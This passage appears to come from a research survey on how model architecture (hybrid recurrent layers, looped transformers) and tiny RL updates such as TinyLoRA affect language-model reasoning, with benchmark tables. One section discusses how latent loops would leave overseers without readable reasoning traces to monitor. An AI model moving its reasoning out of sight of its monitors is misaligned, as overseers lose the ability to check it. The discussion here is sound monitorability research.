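One of the paper's experiments counts against this account. Hybrids without the factor of 2 are much worse at tracking swaps, yet they did about as well in ordinary pre-training. At 1 billion weights, the two versions scored 0.667 and 0.669 on a measure of prediction error, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. But a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, which can't track swaps either, scored 0.698 at that size, worse than the transformer. Gated DeltaNet clearly helps, but perhaps not because it can track swaps.

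*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that the hybrid predicted text better overall, particularly words that carry content. The transformer was competitive, and sometimes better, when the next token repeated something earlier in the text.

### Two architectures, with and without a trace

Merrill and colleagues then put Olmo Hybrid through part of Olmo 3's post-training. SFT on long reasoning traces produced a Think model. A second round of SFT, on responses without traces, produced an Instruct model. Olmo 3 had been through the same stages, so the comparison covers four models.

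| Test | Olmo 3, trace | Olmo Hybrid, trace | Olmo 3, no trace | Olmo Hybrid, no trace | Average effect of trace | Average effect of hybrid design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | +48.4 | −0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | +61.2 | −1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 65.5 | 20.0 | 21.3 | +46.0 | −0.5 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 36.8 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
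| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 71.9 | +8.2 | +5.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other four. On AIME 2025, the Think version of Olmo 3 scored 50.4 points more than the Instruct version, and the difference for Olmo Hybrid was 46.4, an average of 48.4. The hybrid scored 2.4 points lower than the transformer with a trace and 1.6 higher without one, an average difference of −0.4. The trace added 4 points more to the transformer's score than to the hybrid's (50.4 minus 46.4). This difference is the interaction, and it equals slightly more than one AIME problem. With only 30 problems, neither the interaction nor the −0.4 is distinguishable from zero.

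On MMLU, the hybrid kept its advantage from pre-training, with an average effect more than half as large as that of the trace. The advantage didn't carry over to competition mathematics. This makes it hard to attribute the AIME result to a test that can't detect large differences between the models.

The 48.4-point gap is mainly between a model that writes a trace and a closely related model that no longer does. The Instruct models had also been trained on traces, but later training on plain answers stopped them from writing traces, as it did with the models that Twist and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry questions. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the models learned from training on traces.

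The training data also differed slightly. Olmo Hybrid's Think stage included extra tool-use examples, which made it about 5% longer in tokens, while the Instruct data was identical. A difference of that size can't explain a 48-point effect, but it could easily hide or create a two-point gap between the architectures.

The gap was much larger after a third stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. After DPO, still without a reasoning trace, Olmo 3 scored 20.4% on AIME 2025 and Olmo Hybrid scored 10.2%, but Olmo Hybrid led on a test of chat quality, 56.3% to 43.3%. The architecture effect of −0.4 therefore holds for two stages of training, and the same calculation after another stage would have given a different result.

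It is also hard to tell whether such gaps come from the architecture or the software around it. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team switched off two speed optimisations. Merrill and colleagues suspect one of these introduces tiny rounding differences that build up as the recurrent layers repeatedly update their memory. When they stored that memory at higher precision, they got similar scores with the optimisation switched back on.

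### Opposite results on two kinds of problem

Benchmarks like AIME mix many skills, so two architectures could have different strengths that cancel out. Rawat and colleagues looked for such differences by giving both Olmo designs five synthetic tasks. With reasoning traces, the two designs did well on different tasks.

The hybrid did better on a chain of collisions, in which particles on a line exchange velocities when they meet. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, it got 94% right and the transformer 49%. The hybrid also had the best result on a bracket-matching task, 79% against the transformer's best of 67%. The transformer did better on layered arithmetic, where each new variable is a sum or difference of earlier ones. With 32 input variables and 32 layers, it got 56% right and the hybrid 30%.

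Rawat and colleagues see a pattern in which the hybrid is better at updating a state many times and the transformer is better at retrieving many separate facts. This fits the theory, but another of their tasks fits it less well. When two particles exchange velocities, the model has to do the same thing as when two variables exchange values. Yet on the task with swapped variables and a list of bits, the two Think models scored about the same, both falling from nearly 100% to around chance, so an advantage in following swaps can't by itself explain the collision result.

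The Instruct models are a more direct test of the theory, because they can't rely on a trace. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve the bit-list task in a single pass. On that task, the hybrid Instruct model got 32–43% right and the transformer 43–53%. The answer is always 0 or 1, so guessing at random would score 50%. Small hybrids learned the task when they trained on it, but a hybrid with 7 billion weights didn't learn it from ordinary pre-training and post-training.

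The Think models probably also differed in post-training. Rawat and colleagues list the same three stages for all four models: SFT, DPO and RLVR. But the names of both hybrid checkpoints include "SFT", and Merrill and colleagues describe only early work towards RLVR for the hybrid, with no finished model. The transformer apparently completed all three stages and the hybrid Think model only the first. If so, either architecture or post-training could be responsible for the gaps in the collision and arithmetic results.

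The 4,000-token limit on the Think models' traces further complicates the comparison. With 64 particles and 64 collisions, the transformer often reached this limit before answering, while the hybrid still got 75% right. A model that works through the same steps in fewer tokens would have an advantage here even if it made as many mistakes per step.

### Larger differences when models can't write a trace

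Architecture matters much more in experiments that remove the trace. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained small networks from scratch on five artificial tasks. One task lists which item follows which, in scrambled order, and asks for the item several places after a given one. The network has to answer immediately, because a trace would reduce the problem to a series of single lookups.

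All the networks saw the same data for the same number of steps. A standard transformer trained on questions with up to eight hops got almost none of the four-hop questions right. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers, which add to each token's representation a weighted sum of its own representation and those of the three tokens before it. These layers increased the number of weights by about half a percent, and the transformer then answered more than half of the eight-hop questions correctly. Similar layers raised the number of hops that gated linear attention, a simple recurrent design, could handle from one to four.

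When every network had Canon layers, the recurrent designs stored about 40% more knowledge per weight, while the transformers could reason through two to four times as many hops. The recurrent networks had more than enough memory for the task, but errors accumulated as they compressed and retrieved information.

These are differences in what networks learn from a fixed amount of training. Allen-Zhu expects that, with unlimited training, a transformer without Canon layers would eventually catch up on one of the hardest tasks. Speed of learning still matters in practice, and it could also affect models that write traces. If a network can take four steps internally for each step it writes, eight written steps cover 32 internal steps, so a model with a better architecture might need a shorter trace for the same problem.

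In a follow-up at a more realistic scale, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each, with matched data and carefully tuned learning rates. The recurrent models' average scores on 13 standard benchmarks matched or beat those of the transformers. For example, an 8-billion-weight Gated DeltaNet model scored 67.9 and the corresponding transformer scored 67.1.

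The same two models scored very differently on a simple recall test. Each read five sentences giving people's years of birth, spread through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and had to repeat the first person's year. The transformer was right 98.2% of the time and the recurrent model 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best recurrent model of that size scored 50.2%. The standard benchmarks did not reveal this difference because they had mostly tested knowledge stored in the weights.

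A second test added a step. The model read three sentences giving people's years of birth and three more saying that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, then had to complete a sentence with the right year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that lead when the input included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu also tried several kinds of hybrid, and none could do the task reliably.

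Equal scores are weak evidence about the architectures when every model is close to guessing. Allen-Zhu often reads such a result as "this experiment cannot tell them apart". The Olmo models have this problem on AIME when they answer without a reasoning trace, because they solved only two or three of the 30 problems. Tracking state internally should help most when a model can't write out intermediate steps, but those scores are too low to show whether it does.

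### Changing the layers of a model that can already reason

Researchers have also replaced layers after training. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes how to convert two transformers, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, into hybrids and then restore their abilities through distillation. After the same amount of distillation, hybrids with Mamba-3 layers and hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers scored about the same on AIME and MATH500. Two other conversions skipped the distillation and lost much of the models' reasoning ability. Earlier projects also moved reasoning from trained transformers into networks with Mamba layers, producing M1 and Apriel-H1.

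The ability to reason at length therefore doesn't depend on one type of layer. But these hybrids started from transformers that already had the ability, so they don't show that a hybrid would have learned it equally well if trained from scratch. Olmo Hybrid provides more direct evidence, because it was trained from scratch and scored 55.2% on AIME 2025.

Recurrent layers can also affect how much a model writes. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) changed how quickly these layers forget in Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid reasoning models from Alibaba. The rate depends on one stored number per recurrent head, 288 of them in the smallest model tested. Doubling the rate squares the fraction of its memory that each head keeps at each token, so a head that kept 99% would keep 98%, and would lose half its memory in about 34 tokens instead of 69.

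Doubling the forgetting rate shortened traces by 12–23% on a set of competition problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting made traces up to 61% longer and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. Faster forgetting raised the smallest model's accuracy from 66.5% to 76.0%, mainly because more traces finished within the token limit. The edit seems to have had more effect on when the models stopped writing than on which problems they could solve.

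Hybrids also need less computing time to generate traces, which could matter for reinforcement learning. Merrill and colleagues project that generating the answers for one training run, with a limit of 32,000 tokens each, would take 73,800 processor-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,200 with Olmo Hybrid, or 58,900 with the slower settings that the hybrid needed for accurate results. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time could therefore train the hybrid on more answers, and that alone might make it reason better.

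### How far the comparison reaches

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both write one token at a time and feed it back into the network, and both have attention layers that can look up any earlier part of a trace. These features are what make a trace useful as memory, but the comparison can't measure how much they matter because both models have them. The −0.4-point difference on AIME 2025 is an estimate of the effect of replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. A more drastic change could have a different effect.

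A purely recurrent model would be a more demanding test. Some of the distilled models in the last section wrote about 14,000 tokens per AIME problem, and Allen-Zhu's recurrent models had trouble finding a fact among 4,000 tokens. A recurrent model writing at that length might fail to retrieve its own earlier results unless it learned to repeat them often. Diffusion language models depart even further from the loop that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid share, because they fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several rounds.

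Using the same training for both designs isn't entirely neutral either. Olmo 3's developers chose its post-training data based on what worked on transformers, and Merrill and colleagues expect that data adapted to the hybrid could improve its results on AIME. Guha and colleagues found that the strongest teacher isn't always the best one, which suggests that the best traces for one student may not be the best for another. A fairer comparison would use the best recipe for each design, but then the training would no longer be the same.

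## Whether loops inside the network can replace written steps

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have different layers, but both can extend their serial computation by writing tokens and reading them back. A looped model can extend it without writing tokens, by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, each time on the output of the previous run. If loops could replace a written trace, that would be strong evidence for the architectural view, because a model could work through a long problem without learning to write out its steps.

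A model that runs a block of $k$ layers $L$ times has the weights of only $k$ layers, but it has the depth of an ordinary network with $kL$ layers and does about as much computation per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. The smaller one runs its 24 layers four times, so each token goes through 96 layer steps.

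Ouro can also stop early. After each loop it produces a prediction for the next token and a probability of stopping there. If that probability is 0.1 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the software stops looping once this total passes a chosen threshold. On MMLU, the smaller Ouro got about 66% right with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

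A loop can carry more information to the next pass than a written token can. Ouro's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so one written token can carry at most 15.6 bits. A loop passes on the whole internal state, which is 2,048 numbers for every position in the text, and updates all those positions at once. But each written token adds a new position that later passes can look up, so writing out steps gives the model more memory, while looping reworks the positions already there.

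### Ten loops against ten tokens

In theory, loops let a transformer solve the five-cup problem for any number of swaps. An ordinary transformer that merges the swaps in pairs runs out of layers as the number of swaps grows, but a looped model can run its layers again. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) construct a single set of weights that can imitate a given finite automaton on inputs of any length. For an input of length $n$, eight layers repeat $\log_2 n$ times (rounded up) and another nine run once, so 1,000 swaps take ten loops, or 89 layer steps. If an ordinary transformer used written steps instead, and their number grew only as fast as $\log n$, it would stay within TC0 and probably couldn't solve the problem.

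Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for checking whether a route connects two nodes of a graph. Each loop doubles the length of the routes the network can detect, from one edge to two, then four, then eight. The construction needs $n^3$ filler tokens for a graph of $n$ nodes, or a million for 100 nodes, so it replaces sequential steps with a large amount of parallel work.

They also tested whether training finds solutions of this kind, using ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers and a task much like the five cups. Among the best models at each depth, every 4.8 extra layers or so doubled the length of list a model could track. In their theory, a network without loops needs four extra layers per doubling, so the trained models came close. Widening a six-layer network helped far less, because the width had to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

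Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe the difference more generally. Adding 32 numbers takes 31 additions, but if the network adds them in pairs, these fall into only five levels. A trace that records one operation per token must have a length proportional to the number of operations, while a looped model can do a whole level at once, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the number of levels. But the network in their proof has to be wide enough to hold all the results at the same time.

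Xu and Sato trained small models on four tasks. To combine 64 rearrangements with 100% accuracy, models with loops needed six loops and models that wrote traces needed 32 steps. With 16 steps, the latter got 0.8% right. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy and 64 written steps gave 82.5%. On the other two tasks, 64 written steps beat eight loops, by 94.8% to 90.7% on edit distance (the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another) and by 100% to 99.0% on finding routes in graphs. One loop takes more computation than one written step because it recomputes the whole sequence. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is fair because modern hardware does this parallel work efficiently, so the waiting time is similar.

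### Where written steps keep an advantage

Some problems, such as working out the result of an arbitrary Boolean circuit, don't seem to divide into parallel work. Unless every problem in P can be solved quickly in parallel, a logarithmic number of loops isn't enough to solve the circuit problem, whereas a written trace of polynomial length is. A polynomial number of loops could also be enough, because Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate $T$ written steps with $T$ loops, though this saves no steps.

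Traces can also use randomness. Software samples each token, so a model can try random cases and write down the results. This helps with estimating how many solutions a problem has when there are too many to list. Random sampling works well for some of these problems, and nobody knows an equally good method without it. Xu and Sato prove that traces can solve certain counting problems that loops can't, assuming that randomness is necessary. Their looped model uses no randomness until it writes an output token, so the theorem wouldn't cover a design that fed random numbers into the loops.

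### Knowing and working out

Saunshi and colleagues tested loops in language models by pre-training networks of several sizes on 250 billion tokens. The largest had 24 layers and about 1 billion weights. The looped models in the table below match its depth and computation but have half or one-sixth as many layers of weights. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the other columns are percentages.

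| Model | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Reading comprehension | Mathematics word problems | Variable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

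Looping the four-layer model closed about half the gap to the 24-layer model in perplexity and in recalling facts. It closed 77% of the gap on word problems, and the looped model outperformed the larger one on variable assignment.

Greater depth probably doesn't explain that last result, because the hardest variable-assignment questions, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", take only two lookups, and 24 layers are plenty for that. It seems more likely that reusing the same weights pushes the network towards learning general procedures. Saunshi and colleagues found support for this in an ordinary 24-layer model. They added a term to its training loss that made successive four-layer blocks resemble one another without forcing them to be identical, leaving the model's depth and number of weights unchanged. At the best setting, its score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems and from 47.5%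 to 57.2% on variable assignment, with almost no change in perplexity.

Zhu and colleagues separated stored knowledge from its use more directly. They trained small networks on invented biographies, each giving a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer, and calculated how much of this each network had memorised. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight with or without loops, so one with 10 million weights would hold roughly 20 million bits.

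Loops made a large difference when the networks had to combine what they knew. In one task, they had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23, and give the answer immediately. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer network got 11.0% right, the same network looped four times got 92.2%, and an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8%. In another task, the networks learned single facts about people and then answered questions that linked three of them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Networks with more loops learned to answer these questions from fewer examples.

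Extra loops add no weights, so they don't let a network store more facts. But to answer a question that links facts, a network must look up one fact before it can look up the next. Suppose the question is who taught A's instructor, and an ordinary network identifies the instructor at layer 20. If the fact about who taught the instructor is stored in layer 10, the computation has already passed it. A looped network runs layer 10 again on the next loop and can look up the fact then. Zhu and colleagues conjecture an explanation along these lines. If they are right, the number of weights would limit how much a model can store, and depth would limit how much of that knowledge it can combine without writing anything down.

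The separation isn't complete, since looping the four-layer model in the table raised its recall of facts from 1.8% to 6.7%. Recalling a fact from ordinary text may itself take several steps.

### What one extra loop is worth

Loops save weights but not computation, so whether they look worthwhile depends on whether researchers compare models with equal weights or equal computation. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models with two to three times as many weights. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro runs four loops, so it should be compared with a model of about 10.4 billion weights. Ouro's main comparisons are also with other developers' models, which were trained on different data. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Ouro on 7.7 trillion, so training Ouro took less computation in total,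 even though Ouro uses more per token.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a price on each loop. They trained 116 models, all with a depth of 20 layer steps. Some had 20 separate layers. Others had two layers at each end and a middle block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. They then fitted the loss with

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

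where $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of weights in the looped block, $r$ the number of times it runs, $N_{\text{once}}$ the number of other weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. If $\varphi$ were 1, running a block again would be worth as much as adding a new block. If it were 0, the extra runs would be worthless.

The estimate of $\varphi$ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore equivalent to $4^{0.46} = 1.89$ separate blocks, but uses the computation of four. In one example, a looped model with 410 million weights does as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. A better way of carrying information from one loop to the next raised $\varphi$ to 0.65, and a common shortcut in training lowered it to 0.38.

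This penalty is in prediction loss, and the results in the last section suggest that the effect on reasoning could be different. On word problems and variable assignment, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, whereas Saunshi and colleagues saw large gains on similar tasks. One possible reason is that the models Schwethelm and colleagues trained were too small to do these tasks well enough for a difference to show. By the usual estimate, the 24-layer model in the table took about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train, nearly four times as many as their largest models.

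Gao and colleagues report more favourable results with Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion weights, about 2 billion of them active for each token. Loopie runs each layer twice before going to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model of 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, that took the same time per training step. Loopie was behind at first but moved ahead after about 600 billion training tokens, and smaller versions also beat their ordinary counterparts.

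Loopie and the comparison model trained for the same amount of time, but the team estimates that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much computation. Loopie stores fewer layers, which frees memory, and the team used that memory to process larger batches more efficiently. This saves money for a developer who pays for processors by the hour, but it doesn't show that a loop helps more than a new layer at equal computation. The eight benchmarks in this comparison also lean towards general knowledge and common sense, and none tests competition mathematics.

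Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that the timing of the loops matters. At $10^{20}$ operations, an ordinary transformer needed 1.36 times as much computation to match a model that started with few loops and added more during training. The ratio was 1.55 when each added pass had its own weights. It was 1.25 for a transformer with no loops but with one feature of looped designs, a step between blocks that rescales the activations and adds back the output of the early layers. Much of the advantage over an ordinary transformer may therefore have little to do with reusing weights. Loops did better when data was scarce. When models were trained ten times on the same 100 million tokens, loops reduced overfitting, and the ordinary design needed 2.2 times as much computation to match them.

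HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion weights that also reuses its layers, has perhaps the most striking result for its cost. Chen and colleagues describe it as competitive on reasoning benchmarks with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights, after about $1,500 of training on 40 billion tokens. But it trained on pairs of instructions and responses, whereas most models start with raw text. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to isolate how much the loops contribute.

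| Looped model and its rival | Weights | Depth | Computation | Result for the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunshi and colleagues: 4 layers looped six times, against 4 layers | Equal | Six times greater | Six times greater | Better on every measure |
| Saunshi and colleagues: the same model, against 24 layers | Fewer | Equal | Equal | Worse prediction and recall, mixed on reasoning |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Fewer | Equal | Equal | Worse prediction, no clear difference on reasoning |
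| Gao and colleagues: Loopie | Fewer | Slightly greater | About 42% more, in equal time | Better average score |
| Chen and colleagues: loops added during training | Equal | Greater by the end | Equal | Better prediction |
| Zhu and colleagues: Ouro 2.6B, against Qwen3-8B | Fewer | Greater | More per token, less in total | Similar scores, from different data |
| HRM-Text, against larger open models | Fewer | Not matched | Not matched | Similar scores, from different data |

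### Looped models still learn from traces

Neither Ouro nor Loopie reached its best scores through loops alone. Ouro's mid-training included about 90 billion tokens from question-and-answer datasets, many with reasoning traces. The reasoning versions then went through supervised fine-tuning on 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and code, including traces from *OpenThoughts*. These models loop four times for each token and also write long traces. The main results include no version trained without this data, so we can't tell from them how well Ouro would reason if it had loops but trained only on plain text.

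Ouro's scores collapse without the loops. On AIME 2025, the smaller reasoning model scored 0.3% with one loop, 25.0% with two and 46.3% with four. This drop doesn't measure how much looping contributed, because a model trained to spread its work over four loops will probably do badly when stopped after one. Running more loops than in training didn't help much either, with scores of 47.0% at five loops and 38.0% at eight. Extra loops make a network more powerful in theory, but Ouro wasn't trained to use them.

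It is also unclear how far ahead of ordinary models Ouro is. Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller Ouro model scored 65.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary reasoning model of similar size. When Gao and colleagues tested the same two models, Ouro scored 50.8% and Qwen3 scored 49.6%. On AIME 2025 they still found Ouro ahead by about nine points, or fewer than three problems.

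Loopie comes closer to a test of what traces add. After pre-training, it was trained on 2 trillion tokens of supervised data covering reasoning, code, mathematics and other tasks, and then with RLVR. It then scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, against 90.1% for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, and both scored 83.8% on AIME 2025. Gao and colleagues report that the supervised stage raised scores on hard mathematics and coding problems, while further ordinary pre-training left them about the same. They don't give the size of these changes or separate the effect of the traces from that of the other supervised data. But the model had loops in both cases, so loops and ordinary pre-training weren't enough to produce the gain.

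Loopie also wrote long reasoning traces despite its loops. The team first limited answers to 32,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and planned to double the limit once more than 10% of answers reached it. Two loops per token may let the model do more in each written step, but it still had to learn to write thousands of steps.

### Steps that nobody can read

If loops replaced written steps, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would lose the text they rely on. That text may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but anyone can read it, while a loop leaves only activations. Researchers can convert the state after each loop into a prediction for the next token, but this gives them only a word or part of a word and doesn't explain the computation behind it. According to Gao and colleagues, the evidence that looped models carry out a recognisable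 chain of thought in their activations is mixed.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that Ouro's internal steps are more faithful than a written chain of thought, because they determine the answer. They had the model judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. The answer after two loops matched the answer after four in only 361 cases, so the later loops changed the answer in most cases. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals could predict its eventual answer almost perfectly, which they take to mean that its written reasoning made almost no difference.

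The 361 matches are odd support, because random guesses between the two possible answers would match about 500 times. A rate of 36% suggests that the model leaned towards one answer after two loops and the other after four, but the paper doesn't show that the changes were corrections. Judging whether two short questions mean the same thing also takes little reasoning, so Qwen may not have needed its trace. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is indirect, since they only observed the internal states. A stronger test would alter the state between two loops and check whether the answer changed as predicted.

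## How small a change turns a model into a reasoning model

Looped models such as Ouro and Loopie still needed further training to write long traces. If that training changes very little in a network, most of what the trained model can do was probably already in its weights. Researchers have used this inference to argue that RLVR brings out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one, and have looked for the smallest change that works. Li and colleagues used 17,000 traces to train LoRA corrections with less than 5% as many parameters as the full model, and later updates are far smaller.

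### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris and colleagues get far below that with a method they call TinyLoRA. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest $r$ patterns and changes the matrix to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

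Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe those patterns, and each $P_i$ is an $r \times r$ matrix of fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only $v_1, \dots, v_u$. In the main experiments $r$ is 2. If $u$ is 1, each weight matrix has one trainable number, which controls how much its two strongest patterns are remixed, in proportions set at random before training.

Several matrices can share one trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so giving every matrix its own number requires 196. If up to 16 matrices share each number, 13 are enough, which is apparently the source of the paper's best-known figure. Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the model's 7.6 billion weights.

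With GRPO, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training a single parameter added about four points. SFT did much worse with such small updates, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder competition problems and averaged the scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

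| Starting model | Untrained | Shared dials | One dial per matrix | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16 numbers) | 45.0 (252 numbers) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13 numbers) | 53.2 (196 numbers) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (196 numbers) | 59.5 |

On these figures, training 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-weight Instruct model 9.8 of the 14.9 points that full training gave, and training 196 gave it 12.9. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the best performance on GSM8K. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for similar results.

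### What the starting scores measure

The same paper gives two GSM8K scores for untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the table of benchmark results. According to the table's caption, the untrained and fully trained rows come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). But Zeng and colleagues trained the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and both rows are its scores. The "9.8 of 14.9 points" therefore compares a small update to the Instruct model with full training of a different model, so the true share is unknown.

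The rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B seem to share one starting model, and in those rows the small updates look less impressive. Training 196 parameters gave 6.5 of the 22.3 points gained by full training, and training 392 gave 15.6. On AIME 2024, the model scored 26.7% with 392 trained parameters and 40.0% after full training.

The rise from 76% to 91% may also reflect less improvement in mathematics than it seems to. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores for the Instruct model without this extra training of 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on MATH500. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to handle a particular prompt, or to put its answer where the exact-match check would find it.

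Format details can greatly affect scores. The untrained base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.2% on GSM8K in Zeng and colleagues' tests, 85.4% in Alibaba's, and 75.1% in tests by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. Format is less likely to explain the 95% that the Instruct model reached with 120 trained parameters.

The Instruct model had also had more training than a base model. Alibaba had already trained it on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses, sorted partly by whether their answers matched known answers, and then with GRPO. The 13 numbers measure only the final step that followed this training.

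### How much information a reward carries

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RLVR and SFT by counting bits. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, over three passes. That makes 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each, or at most about 11 kilobytes in total. A worked solution carries many more bits than a reward, but most of them concern its wording and layout.

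SFT doesn't separate the features of a solution that matter from those that don't, so the model has to learn them all, which is more than 13 numbers can store. In RLVR, the model keeps writing new answers. Features unrelated to correctness are equally common in right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples, while the effects of useful features add up.

The two methods also differ in who wrote the text, which may matter as much as the number of bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) describes a teacher trained with ordinary RLVR and a TinyLoRA student that wrote its own answers while the teacher supplied a target for every token. This signal is far denser than a reward, yet on mathematics the student earned about 10% more reward than one trained directly with RLVR for the same number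 of steps. So a model can learn from a dense signal through a tiny update, at least when it writes the text itself. The compressed students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard LoRA in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

The bit count has another consequence, which Zhu and colleagues turn into a guarantee. An update that fits into $C$ bits can't memorise many answers, so a model that does well on its training problems should also do well on new ones of the same kind. If researchers sample many answers to each of $m$ training problems, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on new problems falls short of the training accuracy by at most about

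$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Thirteen two-byte numbers hold 208 bits. With 7,500 problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 0.10, so a model that scores 91% on the training problems would score at least about 81% on new ones. For a million two-byte numbers, the formula gives 27, or 2,700 percentage points, so it guarantees no minimum score on new problems.

### Which tokens change

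Akgül and colleagues looked for the change in the models' output instead of their weights. They studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, and compared which token each model ranked first at every position in answers to MATH500 problems. At only 1.0–4.1% of positions, the trained model's top token was one the base model had ranked second to fifth, typically second. At no more than 0.12% of positions, it was a token outside the base model's top five. The changes occurred where the base model spread its probability over several possible next tokens.

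The researchers then had each base model write answers and inserted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Because both models always chose their most probable token, this necessarily reproduced the trained model's own answers, and therefore its exact accuracy. Inserting random alternatives didn't help.

Experiments that sample tokens at random avoid this problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested several changes to the base model's writing on 120 AIME problems.

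| What wrote the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

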